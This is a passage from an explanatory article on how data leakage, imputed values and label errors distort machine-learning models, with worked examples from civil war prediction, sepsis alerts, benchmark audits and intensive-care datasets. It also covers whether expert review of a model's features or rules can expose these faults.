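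Here the leak was in a feature with a harmless name, the number of conditions on a patient's record. The team's model had an AUC of 0.80 when it was restricted to a linear effect for this number. Fitting a separate effect for each value raised the AUC to 0.88. Rosset and colleagues point out that such a large jump from such a small change should make a modeller suspicious.

An expert would not object to "number of conditions" on a list of features, but might have caught this leak from the curve. It would show that patients with nothing wrong on their records were among the most likely to have pneumonia, which makes no medical sense. The team found the leak by exploring the data, so nobody knows whether a doctor would have spotted it. The leak was also easy to exploit by accident, since software that built features automatically reached the same AUC of 0.88 without being given the telltale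 combination. A feature built that way may be too complicated for anyone to judge.

### Civil wars that predict themselves

Kapoor and Narayanan relied on other people's criticisms except in one field, civil war prediction, where they checked the studies themselves. They checked all 12 studies they found with complete code and data, and four had errors. These four were the only ones that claimed complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression: Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019). Kapoor and Narayanan reran each of the four analyses as published and then with the leak removed. The first three rows of the table below show AUCs, and the last shows the share of correct predictions. Where a study had several models of the same kind, the table shows the one that did best after correction.

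| Study | Source of the leak | Complex model, before and after | Logistic regression, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Filled gaps in training and test data together | 0.95, 0.64 | 0.82, 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reused the filled-in data | 0.91, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.79 |
| Wang | Reused the filled-in data | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Features that recorded the war | 99.0%, 97.4% | 98.7%, 97.2% |

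The small fall in the last row matters because civil war is rare and tends to continue from one year to the next. Predicting that each country will repeat the previous year is 97.5% accurate, and none of the corrected models beat that.

In the first study, over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no values there. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with software that estimates missing values from patterns in the rest of the data. They ran it on the training and test sets together, and included the labels that marked each test case as a war or a peaceful year. The estimated values were therefore fitted to the labels the model was supposed to predict.

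Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect in a simulation with one invented feature and 2,000 cases. They deleted a share of the feature's values at random, filled the gaps in the same way, and tested a model on half the cases. The model appeared more accurate as they deleted more values.

The most important feature in the first study's complex model was agricultural exports as a share of the economy, which a political scientist has no obvious reason to object to. The feature's curve could conceivably have revealed the leak. The invented values for peaceful years fell within a narrow range, so a model that had learned this would show a dip in predicted risk at one particular level of farm exports. Logistic regression can't learn such a dip because it has a single weight per feature, which is why the complex models gained more from the leak. Still, only a very alert expert would work out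 that invented values had caused the dip. Other researchers had already published two critiques of this study's methods, and neither mentioned the problem.

The fourth study is more encouraging for the veto. Its features included the number of civil wars in progress according to other researchers' records, whether the war had ended, and what the rebels wanted. Anyone who knew what these features meant would reject them as predictors of whether a country is at war. The dataset gives them names like "colwars", "sdonset" and "aim", so the expert would also need their definitions. In the earlier version of their survey, Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught the errors in these four studies by reading the papers, but an annotated list of features would probably have been enough for this one.

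But the same study also had leakage through features that no expert would find implausible. Population, income per person and a score for how democratic a country is are all standard in models of civil war, yet a war can change them within the year. If a war makes income collapse, the model can "predict" the war from that collapse. Kapoor and Narayanan kept these features and used the previous year's values instead. The leakage came from the year in which the values were measured, which a feature's name and curve don't show.

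### When a feature records a doctor's suspicion

Medicine has many features like this, which are really connected to the disease but come too late or are too close to the outcome. Some help define the disease. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a review of kidney models, found that many studies predicted the disease from laboratory values that doctors use to define it. Such a model may be useful for sorting records, but its high score doesn't mean it can predict the disease early. In *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* (2026), a study of antenatal care in Tanzania, blood pressure was both a main predictor and part of the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that this is leakage and say their high AUC doesn't represent prediction of future disease.

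A doctor might approve these features because they are so closely connected with the disease. To object, the doctor would have to know how the researchers defined the label.

A subtler kind of leakage comes from clinicians' actions. Doctors measure troponin, a substance in the blood, when they suspect a heart attack. Unlike the result, the order for this test reflects the doctor's suspicion rather than the state of the patient's body. A model can correctly learn that patients with a troponin order are more likely to be having a heart attack, but the doctor learns nothing new from this.

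Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how far a model could get on clinicians' actions alone. They used 42.9 million stays at 973 hospitals and gave the model the charges from the first day, along with details available at admission, such as the patient's age. The charges recorded that someone had ordered a chest X-ray or given aspirin, but contained no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The researchers compared their AUCs with published ones from models that had used full medical records:

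| Outcome | Charges and admission details | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

*Behind the paper*, a plain-language account of the study, adds that the charge models had about 120 features per patient, while the others had about 217,000.

The comparison is rough because the full-record models came from only two hospitals. It also doesn't prove that those models relied on clinicians' actions. They may have got similar information from the test results, and some of the charge models' success came from age and other admission details. But the study does show that a model can score nearly as well as the published ones without using any measurements of the patient's body. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model has detected something the doctors missed.

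Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how a model could mislead a doctor. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model still rates the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to explain the rating, even though it reflects only the doctor's own earlier suspicion.

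This matters most for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives and a warning is useful only if it comes before the staff have noticed. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used medical records system, on hospital stays that included 3,766 with sepsis. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they left out predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness.

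Clinicians often have plenty of time to act before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the onset of sepsis under a standard definition that many models use as their label. A model that makes its prediction during those seven hours may have access to blood tests, cultures and antibiotics that a clinician ordered because they suspected sepsis.

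Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers behind the Epic evaluation, said in a news release that the team suspects that some of the model's data encodes clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. This is reasonable, but the fall in AUC could have another cause. Patients get sicker as sepsis develops, so any model should be less accurate in the early hours, even one that uses only heart rate and temperature. The evaluation shows that the model gave no useful early warning at that hospital, but does not establish how much of its later success came from data that encoded clinicians' suspicion. A spokesperson for Epic replied that other organisations that work differently had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

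Whether a clinician's order counts as leakage depends on what the model is for. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need can fairly use every order on file, because the orders will be there when it makes the forecast. An early warning of sepsis has to come before the doctor has thought of it, when there is no order to use. Rosset and colleagues similarly argue that using the patient ID numbers in the KDD Cup could have been legitimate if they had merely reflected regions with different cancer rates, though a direct record of the region would have been better.

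Blood cultures are obviously relevant to sepsis, but an expert who finds "blood culture" near the top of a sepsis model's feature list also has to ask when the entry reached the record, why someone created it, and whether the doctor would already know by then what the model is supposed to reveal. People who work on the ward are well placed to answer these questions, often better than the developers. But "blood culture" could refer to the order, the time of the order or the result, and unless the display shows which one the model uses, even an experienced doctor would have to guess.

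## When do label errors change what a model relies on?

An expert who reviews a model's features never sees the labels the model learned from, so the expert can notice wrong labels only if they change the effect the model assigns to some feature. Whether they do depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many, though most audits have focused on the number.

### How auditors count wrong labels

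Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, carried out the best-known audit. They examined ten popular collections of images, text and sound that researchers use to test models. The larger collections had far too many labels to recheck by hand, so the team first picked out suspicious ones with a method called confident learning:

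1. Train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and rotate until every item has a prediction from a model that did not learn from it. Each prediction is a set of probabilities, such as 70% dog, 20% coyote and 10% for everything else.
2. Work out a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" among the items that carry that label.
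3. Count the items labelled "coyote" whose probability of "dog" reaches the dog threshold. These are probably mislabelled dogs. Doing this for every pair of classes, and rescaling the counts to the size of each class, gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
4. Rank the items by the probability of their own label minus the highest probability of any other label. Flag the lowest-ranked items, up to the number estimated in step 3.

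Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then independently judged each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they checked only a sample. They compared the item with clear examples of its labeled class and of the class the model predicted, and said whether it belonged to the first, the second, both or neither. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The final error rates averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles.

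That average is a minimum, because the workers saw only flagged items. For ImageNet, a large set of photographs, experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged images and judged 16% of their labels wrong. This would raise ImageNet's error rate from about 6% to nearly 20%. But more than half of these extra errors were images that fitted two labels, a milder fault than labelling a dog as a coyote.

Audits of language-model tests have mostly found error rates above 3.3%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) manually rechecked a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites the resulting estimate that 6.49% of the questions contain errors. The Jais team also reviewed questions that strong models had got wrong in the Arabic tests it used, and removed 5.3% of 69,168 items. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge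 to 18.2% in a medical test.

Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder test, with questions at the limit of expert knowledge. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Hard tests may attract errors because their makers often keep the items that models fail, and a model that answers correctly still fails an item whose label is wrong. In ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, human checkers judged about 41% of the labels they reviewed to be wrong, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). The question itself can also be faulty, and *HLE-Verified* (2026), another review of Humanity's Last Exam, includes some that don't give enough information to have a right answer.

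MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can work out standard clinical scores from a patient's notes. To make the labels, its creators had GPT-4 extract the relevant values from the notes and used short programs to calculate the scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of a later model recompute each score without seeing the original answer, and normally accepted a result if at least four agreed. At least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused two blood proteins, and in another the program had counted part of a coma score twice. Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed scores without seeing either answer. They agreed with 10 of the original labels and 37 of the new ones.

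The same team trained two copies of a small language model that differed only in their training labels. On the physicians' 50 cases, accuracy was 38.4% for the copy trained on the original labels and 51.9% for the copy trained on recomputed labels. The gap was smaller, 8.7 points, on a larger set that included less disputed cases. So the wrong labels affected what the model learned, but its accuracy doesn't show what it relied on.

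### When experts give different labels

An auditor can check a clinical score against a formula, but many medical labels are judgements that can be checked only against another expert's judgement. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) studied 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant graded the same 60 patient records from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable). The records listed six measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs.

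The usual measure of agreement in such studies is *kappa*, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two doctors rate the same patients, and each calls half of them severely ill. If they were guessing, they would agree on 50% of patients. If they agree on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

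Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, which they class as minimal agreement, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Models trained on only 60 cases will differ partly by chance, so these figures may understate the consultants' consistency. But the researchers report that the consultants' original grades disagreed to a similar degree.

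Agreement is often higher when the task is to name something visible. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, pathologists reviewed 1,555 images of cancer tissue, and their judgements agreed with the original labels (kappa 0.82).

The Glasgow models also relied on different features. The model trained on consultant 4's grades depended most on the dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, when it graded a patient as stable. The model for consultant 2 depended most on how much oxygen the patient was being given, and the model for consultant 10 used both. A doctor would find any of these features reasonable and wouldn't veto them, even though two different grades for one patient can't both be right if the label was meant to record how ill the patient was.

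A majority vote did not solve the problem. A model trained on the vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the Swiss records, where 1 is perfect. Restricting the vote to consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well raised the score to 0.438. This suggests some consultants had applied the grading scale inconsistently, though the sample is too small to be sure.

### Random errors shrink real effects

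The effect of wrong labels on a model is easiest to work out for a yes-or-no label. Suppose each label has the same chance r of flipping to the opposite answer, whatever the patient's features are. In a group where the true rate of illness is p, the patients labelled as ill are the ill ones whose labels stayed put, plus the healthy ones whose labels flipped:

observed rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

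With r = 0.1, a true rate of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and one of 0.1 becomes 0.18. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 80 percentage points to 64, but the sicker group still looks sicker. Any two groups keep their order as long as r is below 0.5. An expert looking at the model's curves would see the expected shapes, somewhat flattened, and would have no reason to object.

The order also stays the same if ill patients' labels flip more often than healthy patients' labels, provided that the chance of a flip depends on nothing else about the patient. If a healthy patient's label flips with probability a and an ill patient's with probability b, the observed rate is a + (1 − a − b)p, which rises with p as long as a + b < 1. Confident learning assumes errors of roughly this kind, in which the chance of a given mistake depends only on the true class. The best-known estimate of how common label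 errors are comes from this method, so it relies on a model that leaves out the errors most likely to produce a false effect.

Flattening can be severe when the outcome is rare. If a feature raises the true risk from 1% to 3%, random flips with r = 0.1 turn those rates into 10.8% and 12.4%, so a feature that triples the risk appears to raise it by only about 15%. A doctor might notice that a well-known risk factor hardly matters to the model, and that would be a useful warning. But the doctor would have to look for a missing effect, which is not part of vetoing the features a model does use.

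The formula also describes averages, and small groups can depart from them. In a group of 20 patients, r = 0.1 flips two labels on average but occasionally five. Five flips may be enough to put an odd bump in a curve, and an expert could reasonably question that bump even though the errors followed no pattern.

Real mistakes don't seem to be random in this sense. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a way of detecting wrong labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The method ranked wrong labels above right ones with an AUC of 0.99 when the researchers had flipped labels at random, but only 0.91 when the mistakes came from real annotators. Human mistakes are presumably harder to find because people and the model both confuse things that look alike. Northcutt and colleagues also describe the errors in their ten collections as mainly systematic;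 for example, they say a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player.

Systematic errors often come from the instructions or the software. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) argues that error rates above 20% probably come from defective guidelines rather than careless annotators. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traces errors in language-model tests to mechanical labelling rules, ambiguous questions, and mistakes that test makers copied from older datasets. Some of these mistakes also end up in the preference data used to train reward models, which score a language model's answers.

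### Errors that depend on a feature create false effects

Suppose two hospitals of equal size each have a true illness rate of 0.2, and one of them wrongly records 30% of its healthy patients as ill. Its observed rate is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44. A model trained on these labels will learn that being treated at that hospital roughly triples the odds of illness.

Overall, 12% of the labels are wrong. The same number of wrong labels spread at random would have had no such effect:

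| Which labels are wrong | Observed rate, first hospital | Observed rate, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12% of all labels, at random | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 30% of the first hospital's healthy patients | 0.44 | 0.20 |

An audit that reported only the error rate would give the same figure for the last two rows. Someone reviewing features would miss the random errors but might notice the concentrated ones.

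An expert could well veto "hospital" as a cause of illness, but could also miss the fault. Hospitals do differ, so a reviewer might assume that the first one is a specialist centre with sicker patients. And if the developers had left out hospital as a feature, other features might still reveal it, as the image features revealed the patient ID groups in the KDD Cup.

The clearest real case of this pattern comes from RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven student volunteers review all 400,000 labels over about two years, and found 10.5% of them wrong. Some of the pages contained only a notice that the image was not available online. The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 pages, and 375 of those are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 models on the original labels, and all of them classified every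 test page with this phrase as an advertisement, including 11 pages that had other labels. Anyone who saw that a model treated "image not available" as a sign of an advertisement would suspect the data.

Most of the errors in the collection were less conspicuous. Only 1.5% of the labels on résumés were wrong, compared with 31.3% of those on letters, and 84% of the letters that the reviewers moved to another category were really memos. A model trained on these labels may treat a "To" and "From" heading as evidence of a letter, which an office worker might or might not find strange. (The collection's creators had never defined the categories, so the auditors wrote their own definitions, and they admit that the line between letters and memos is often unclear.)

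*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied 736,083 photographs from a Chinese programme that screens people with diabetes for retinal damage. Trained graders had marked which images showed damage serious enough for a referral. The researchers ran an existing model on the images, and ophthalmologists re-examined a sample of those on which the model and the graders disagreed.

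The graders' mistakes followed visible features of the eye. Severe short-sightedness was the most common reason they marked images with no diabetic damage for referral, accounting for 28.5% of these mistakes. They also missed signs of serious disease, and 41.8% of those mistakes involved laser spots, the marks that earlier treatment leaves on the retina. A model trained on these labels might learn to treat severe short-sightedness as a sign of diabetic damage. An eye doctor could object to short-sightedness as a named feature, but this kind of model works from pixels. Wang and colleagues used the labels to test a model, not train one, so nobody knows how strong the false effect would be.

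They estimate that 1.2% of all the labels were wrong. Few of the patients had serious disease, so the errors made up a much larger share of the positive labels. By their figures, about 5,900 of the 45,740 images marked for referral, or 13%, should not have been. The true number may be higher, because the ophthalmologists did not re-examine any image on which the model and the graders agreed.

### Errors that follow the experts' own beliefs

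Suppose doctors believe that a harmless symptom is a sign of a disease. The disease affects 20% of people both with and without the symptom, but doctors wrongly diagnose it in 30% of the healthy people who have the symptom. The observed rate among people with the symptom is then 44%. The arithmetic and the damage to the model are the same as for the two hospitals.

A doctor who shares the belief expects the symptom to matter, so the false effect makes the model look more plausible. If someone corrected the labels and retrained the model, the symptom would have no effect, and the doctor might object to the better model. In this situation, vetoing features is worse than not checking the data at all, because it favours the model trained on corrupted labels.

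Audits are poorly suited to finding such errors because the auditors are usually the same kind of expert looking at the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the label came from a clinician reading the same image the model was given, or the reviewers could not establish where it came from. If early disease doesn't show on an X-ray, the clinician who labels the image will miss it, and the model will learn to miss it too. A second clinician who checks the label against the same X-ray will agree that the tooth is healthy. Shared errors could enter the labels this way, but the review's count doesn't establish how often they do.

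Chest X-rays are a more concrete example. Large public collections such as MIMIC-CXR used software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, and that software often mishandles negation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces the report of a patient with a history of lymphoma and a new fever, whose doctor wanted to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software labelled the image as pneumonia because the word was in the report. When two radiologists reviewed a subset of the images in MIMIC-CXR and a similar collection, they disagreed substantially with the public labels.

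This kind of mistake can happen only when a report mentions pneumonia, which is presumably more likely when a doctor already suspected it. If a hospital used such labels to train a model on patients' records, fever and anything else that makes doctors suspect pneumonia would look more predictive than they are. Rafferty and Rajan did not test for this, but a simple software fault could plausibly produce the effects that a doctor expects to see, even if no doctor had made a wrong diagnosis.

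Software for finding wrong labels has a similar weakness, because it usually checks the labels with a model trained on them. Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the test set of their document collection, where their own review had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Depending on the model used, the method estimated an error rate of only 2.0% to 6.0% and flagged 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the reviewers had questioned. Memos were often labeled as letters in the collection, and the models had learned to make the same error with high confidence. The most accurate of the 11 models they tried found the smallest share of the errors.

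Northcutt and colleagues saw something similar in ImageNet. They ranked 34 models on the images for which the workers had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large model, came first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Some reversal was inevitable, since a model that matches an image's wrong label can't also match the right one. Still, the result fits the idea that more capable models are better at learning systematic mistakes.

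## When have experts found data faults by judging what a model learned?

In one intensive care study, clinicians' opinions of what a model had learned led researchers to two faults in a widely used set of hospital records. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. They used 24,508 cases from between 2001 and 2008 in MIMIC-II, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. The 17 features included age, heart rate and blood urea level, and most were the worst value recorded in the first 24 hours. Digitale and colleagues later used the same method for children on ventilators. In this study, the software produced about 2,000 if-then rules and kept the 126 most useful.

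For each rule, fifteen clinicians then judged on a five-point scale how much higher or lower the risk of death was for patients who fit it. They did not see how many of these patients had died. The task took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds a rule.

The researchers ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk, once by the clinicians' average answer and once by the share of patients who died:

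gap = rank by deaths − rank by clinicians

If the clinicians ranked a group 100th for risk and it ranked 57th by death rate, the gap is −43, which means the clinicians overestimated these patients' risk. The two rankings mostly matched. When the researchers sorted the rules into five bands by the clinicians' answers, the average death rate rose from each band to the next. They then investigated the most extreme 5% of gaps in each direction, which came to 12 rules.

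### Coma scores for patients nobody could test

One of the 12 rules described patients with a fast heartbeat and a very low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well a person responds, from 3 to 15 (fully alert). The clinicians ranked this group 43 places higher for risk than it ranked by death rate. Their ranking was reasonable, because a score that low normally means a patient is deeply unconscious.

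Many of these patients were intubated (they had a breathing tube in the windpipe), so staff couldn't assess their responses. The dataset listed them with the lowest possible score, so that score covered both people who didn't respond and people staff couldn't test.

The features did not include intubation, so the researchers reconstructed the group from MIMIC-III, a later release that includes the same patients. Of the 1,236 patients who scored below 8 and were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. If all the intubated patients had the lowest score, they would have outnumbered the other low-scoring patients by about five to one and brought the death rate for low scores down to about 20%. The PhysioNet team, which publishes the dataset, confirmed the coding by letter.

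This was a real fault in the data, unlike the asthma pattern, which came from accurate records. The entries were wrong, and correcting them would have removed the problem. The deaths were recorded correctly, so it was not a label error. It may not have been a pipeline bug either, since someone may have chosen the lowest score as a convention.

### Oxygen ratios that nobody measured

Two other disputed rules described patients with a high oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a sign of healthy lungs, and the clinicians rated these patients as safer than they turned out to be.

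The ratio was missing for 54% of patients and was filled in with the average of the measured values, 332.6. The two rules applied to patients with ratios above about 337 and 342, cut-offs just high enough to exclude everyone with a filled-in value.

Staff measured the ratio mainly in patients they were worried about. About 6% of patients without a measurement were intubated, compared with 60% of those with one. Most patients with a high measured ratio were therefore on ventilators. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those intubated died, compared with 4.6% of the others. The clinicians' estimate fit the patients who were not intubated, but most of the group were intubated, and 10% of the patients who matched one of the rules died.

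The model was using the ratio as a sign that a patient was on a ventilator. Gennatas and colleagues checked whether the features contained enough information for this, and could predict intubation from the other features with 97% accuracy. Handling the missing values better would have removed the invented ratios, but the model would still have had no direct record of who was on a ventilator.

A list of the most important features would not have revealed the problem. The researchers ranked the features by how much they helped to predict deaths, and again by how much they helped to predict the clinicians' answers. The oxygen ratio came first in both rankings, so anyone who compared them would have concluded that the model and the clinicians agreed about what mattered most. But the clinicians had been thinking about lungs, while the model was using the ratio to pick out ventilated patients.

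### Half the disputes were put down to the clinicians

The 12 disputed rules had several causes:

| Number of rules | The clinicians' estimate of risk | Explanation from Gennatas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too high for patients with very low coma scores | The dataset gave intubated patients the lowest score |
| 2 | Too low for patients with high oxygen ratios | Filled-in ratios, and no feature for intubation |
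| 2 | Too high for patients over about 74 who were otherwise fairly well | The clinicians overestimated the danger of old age |
| 4 | Too low for patients with high urea or bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears | The clinicians underestimated these warning signs |
| 3 | Too high for patients with slower heartbeats and reduced coma scores | None |

Someone who treated every dispute as evidence of bad data would have been right about three rules out of 12, and possibly as many as six, because the three unexplained rules also covered patients with the lowest coma score. The same miscoding may have lowered their death rates.

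The conclusion about old age is also open to doubt. In both of those groups the typical oxygen ratio was exactly 332.6, the value filled in for missing measurements. Many of these older patients presumably seemed too well to need the test. The clinicians may have been right about older intensive care patients in general, and wrong only about the unusually healthy ones in these groups.

This way of choosing rules always picks out the largest gaps, so it will produce disputes however good the data are. A gap is a reason to look at the records, but it isn't by itself evidence that anything is wrong with them.

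### Removing the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues also tested whether the clinicians' answers could improve the model. They removed rules in stages, starting with the most disputed, and measured the model's accuracy on three sets of records:

- MIMIC-II patients whom they had held back from training
- MIMIC-II patients as they appear in MIMIC-III, for which PhysioNet had rebuilt the tables and changed some of the values
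- new patients whom the same hospital treated between 2008 and 2012

Removing rules made the model worse on the held-back patients. On the rebuilt records and the new patients, removing the most disputed rules improved it, but keeping only the 53 least disputed rules made it worse again. The reduced models reached their best accuracy with about 400 training patients, while models that used every rule needed about 800.

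The result on the rebuilt records is the most informative because the patients and outcomes were the same and only the recorded values had changed. Rules that stop working under those conditions probably depended on how someone had coded the data. When the researchers both trained and tested on MIMIC-III, removing disputed rules brought no benefit. The researchers removed rules that the clinicians had misjudged along with rules that came from data faults, so we can't tell how much removing the second group contributed to the gain on the rebuilt records.

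If the model had been tested only on the held-back records, ignoring the clinicians would have looked better, because those records had the same faults as the training records. Listening to the clinicians showed an advantage only when the data changed.

### Two later studies that reported no faults

Digitale and colleagues found no major problem in their records of children on ventilators, which covered 1,436 intubations at two intensive care units in one health system. They trained the model on data from one unit and used the other as an external test. The 25 clinicians' answers on the 46 rules accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the actual success rates.

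The clinicians disagreed with one rule far more than with the rest. It described children who had been on a ventilator for exactly 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than average and had not been charted as ineligible for a breathing trial. The clinicians gave these children the fourth-best chance of success among the 46 groups, but their success rate in the training data was zero, the worst of all.

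The most likely explanation is a misunderstanding about the label. A case counted as a success only if the child was off the ventilator 12 hours later and stayed off it for 48 hours. If nobody had tried to remove the tube, the case counted the same as a failed attempt. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians imagined a child who probably had healthy lungs, because a doctor had judged the child ready after only 12 hours. But most children stayed on the ventilator for several days, and doctors rarely tried to take them off at 12 hours.

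The researchers acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when staff choose to remove the tube, rather than whether removing it would work. This is a problem with the objective, not the records. The clinicians' mistake nearly exposed it, because they had answered the question a doctor would want the model to answer. Chance or a difference between patients may also have contributed, because the success rate for this group was 20% in one test set and 40% in the other.

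Removing the three most disputed rules changed the model's accuracy very little. The AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.799 in the external unit and fell from 0.817 to 0.814 in the original one. The researchers consider the gain too small to matter to patients. It was also the best result from seven versions of the model, and they had no further dataset to confirm the choice on. They had cleaned the intubation and extubation times extensively before training, so they may have removed some faults before any clinician saw a rule.

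In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave their experts less power to reject a rule. They took second-by-second recordings of heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen from 1,702 patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, and trained a model to warn of a dangerous fall in blood pressure or oxygen within three hours. Software extracted 3,198 rules from the model and cut them to 389. Three clinical experts scored each rule from 1 (implausible) to 3 (consistent with practice). The researchers dropped a rule only if all three experts scored it 1 and it was among the least accurate third.

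This condition can explain at most about 130 of the 209 rules they removed. They also dropped rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling. Fifteen experts then reviewed the cases in which each of the remaining 180 rules had raised an alarm, and changed that rule's conditions where they thought it necessary.

The finished system did somewhat better than the original model on patients from the Boston hospital. Its F1 score, which combines the share of emergencies caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.53, compared with 0.46 for the original model at its default setting. It caught 1,045 of 2,529 emergencies, compared with 851 for the original model, but its median warning was shorter, at 20 minutes instead of 30. The researchers also readjusted the rules' thresholds after the experts edited them, so the higher score can't be attributed entirely to the experts.

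The study reports no data fault, and its design made one hard to find, because a rule had to be inaccurate as well as implausible to be removed. A fault in the data can make an implausible rule accurate, at least on records with the same fault. A rule based on the miscoded coma scores could therefore have survived even if every expert had rejected it, as long as it predicted well. The requirement protects useful discoveries from the experts' prejudices, but it also protects the rules that people looking for corrupted data most need to question.

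### Faults in the curves of additive models

The oxygen-ratio fault is also visible in an additive model, which shows a separate curve for each feature. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained one on MIMIC-II to predict deaths in intensive care. The risk fell as the oxygen ratio rose, as expected, but it also dipped sharply at about 323. In their version of the data, 60% of the ratios were missing, and every gap had been filled with the average, 323.6.

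The researchers explained that a nurse or doctor can pinch a patient's fingertip and watch how quickly the colour returns. If it returns quickly, they assume that the patient's oxygen is normal and don't measure the ratio, so the value is missing. The model had therefore learned that patients at 323.6 were healthy, which was true of most of them. But a patient whose measured ratio is 323 is at higher risk, and the model would score them as low-risk. Redrawing the curve can't fix this, because healthy and sick patients share a value. The researchers recommend a separate code for missing ratios.

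They found another fault, which previous users of the data had not noticed, in a set of records of pneumonia patients. The model's curve for heart rate showed a raised risk of death from 38 to 125 beats a minute, which includes every normal heart rate. No patient in the data had a recorded heart rate in that range. Staff had apparently not recorded normal readings, and 91% of patients were listed with a heart rate of zero, the code for a missing value. The model had joined the high risk at very slow heart rates to the high risk at very fast ones. It worked well for patients whose normal heart rate was missing, but would have overestimated the risk of anyone whose normal heart rate had been recorded.

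Machine-learning researchers found these faults, though a doctor would probably have objected to both curves too. Part of this checking can be automated. Chen and colleagues wrote software that checks for an abnormal spike at a feature's average value. It flagged 4 of 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II, including heart rate, where the researchers had missed the spike by eye.

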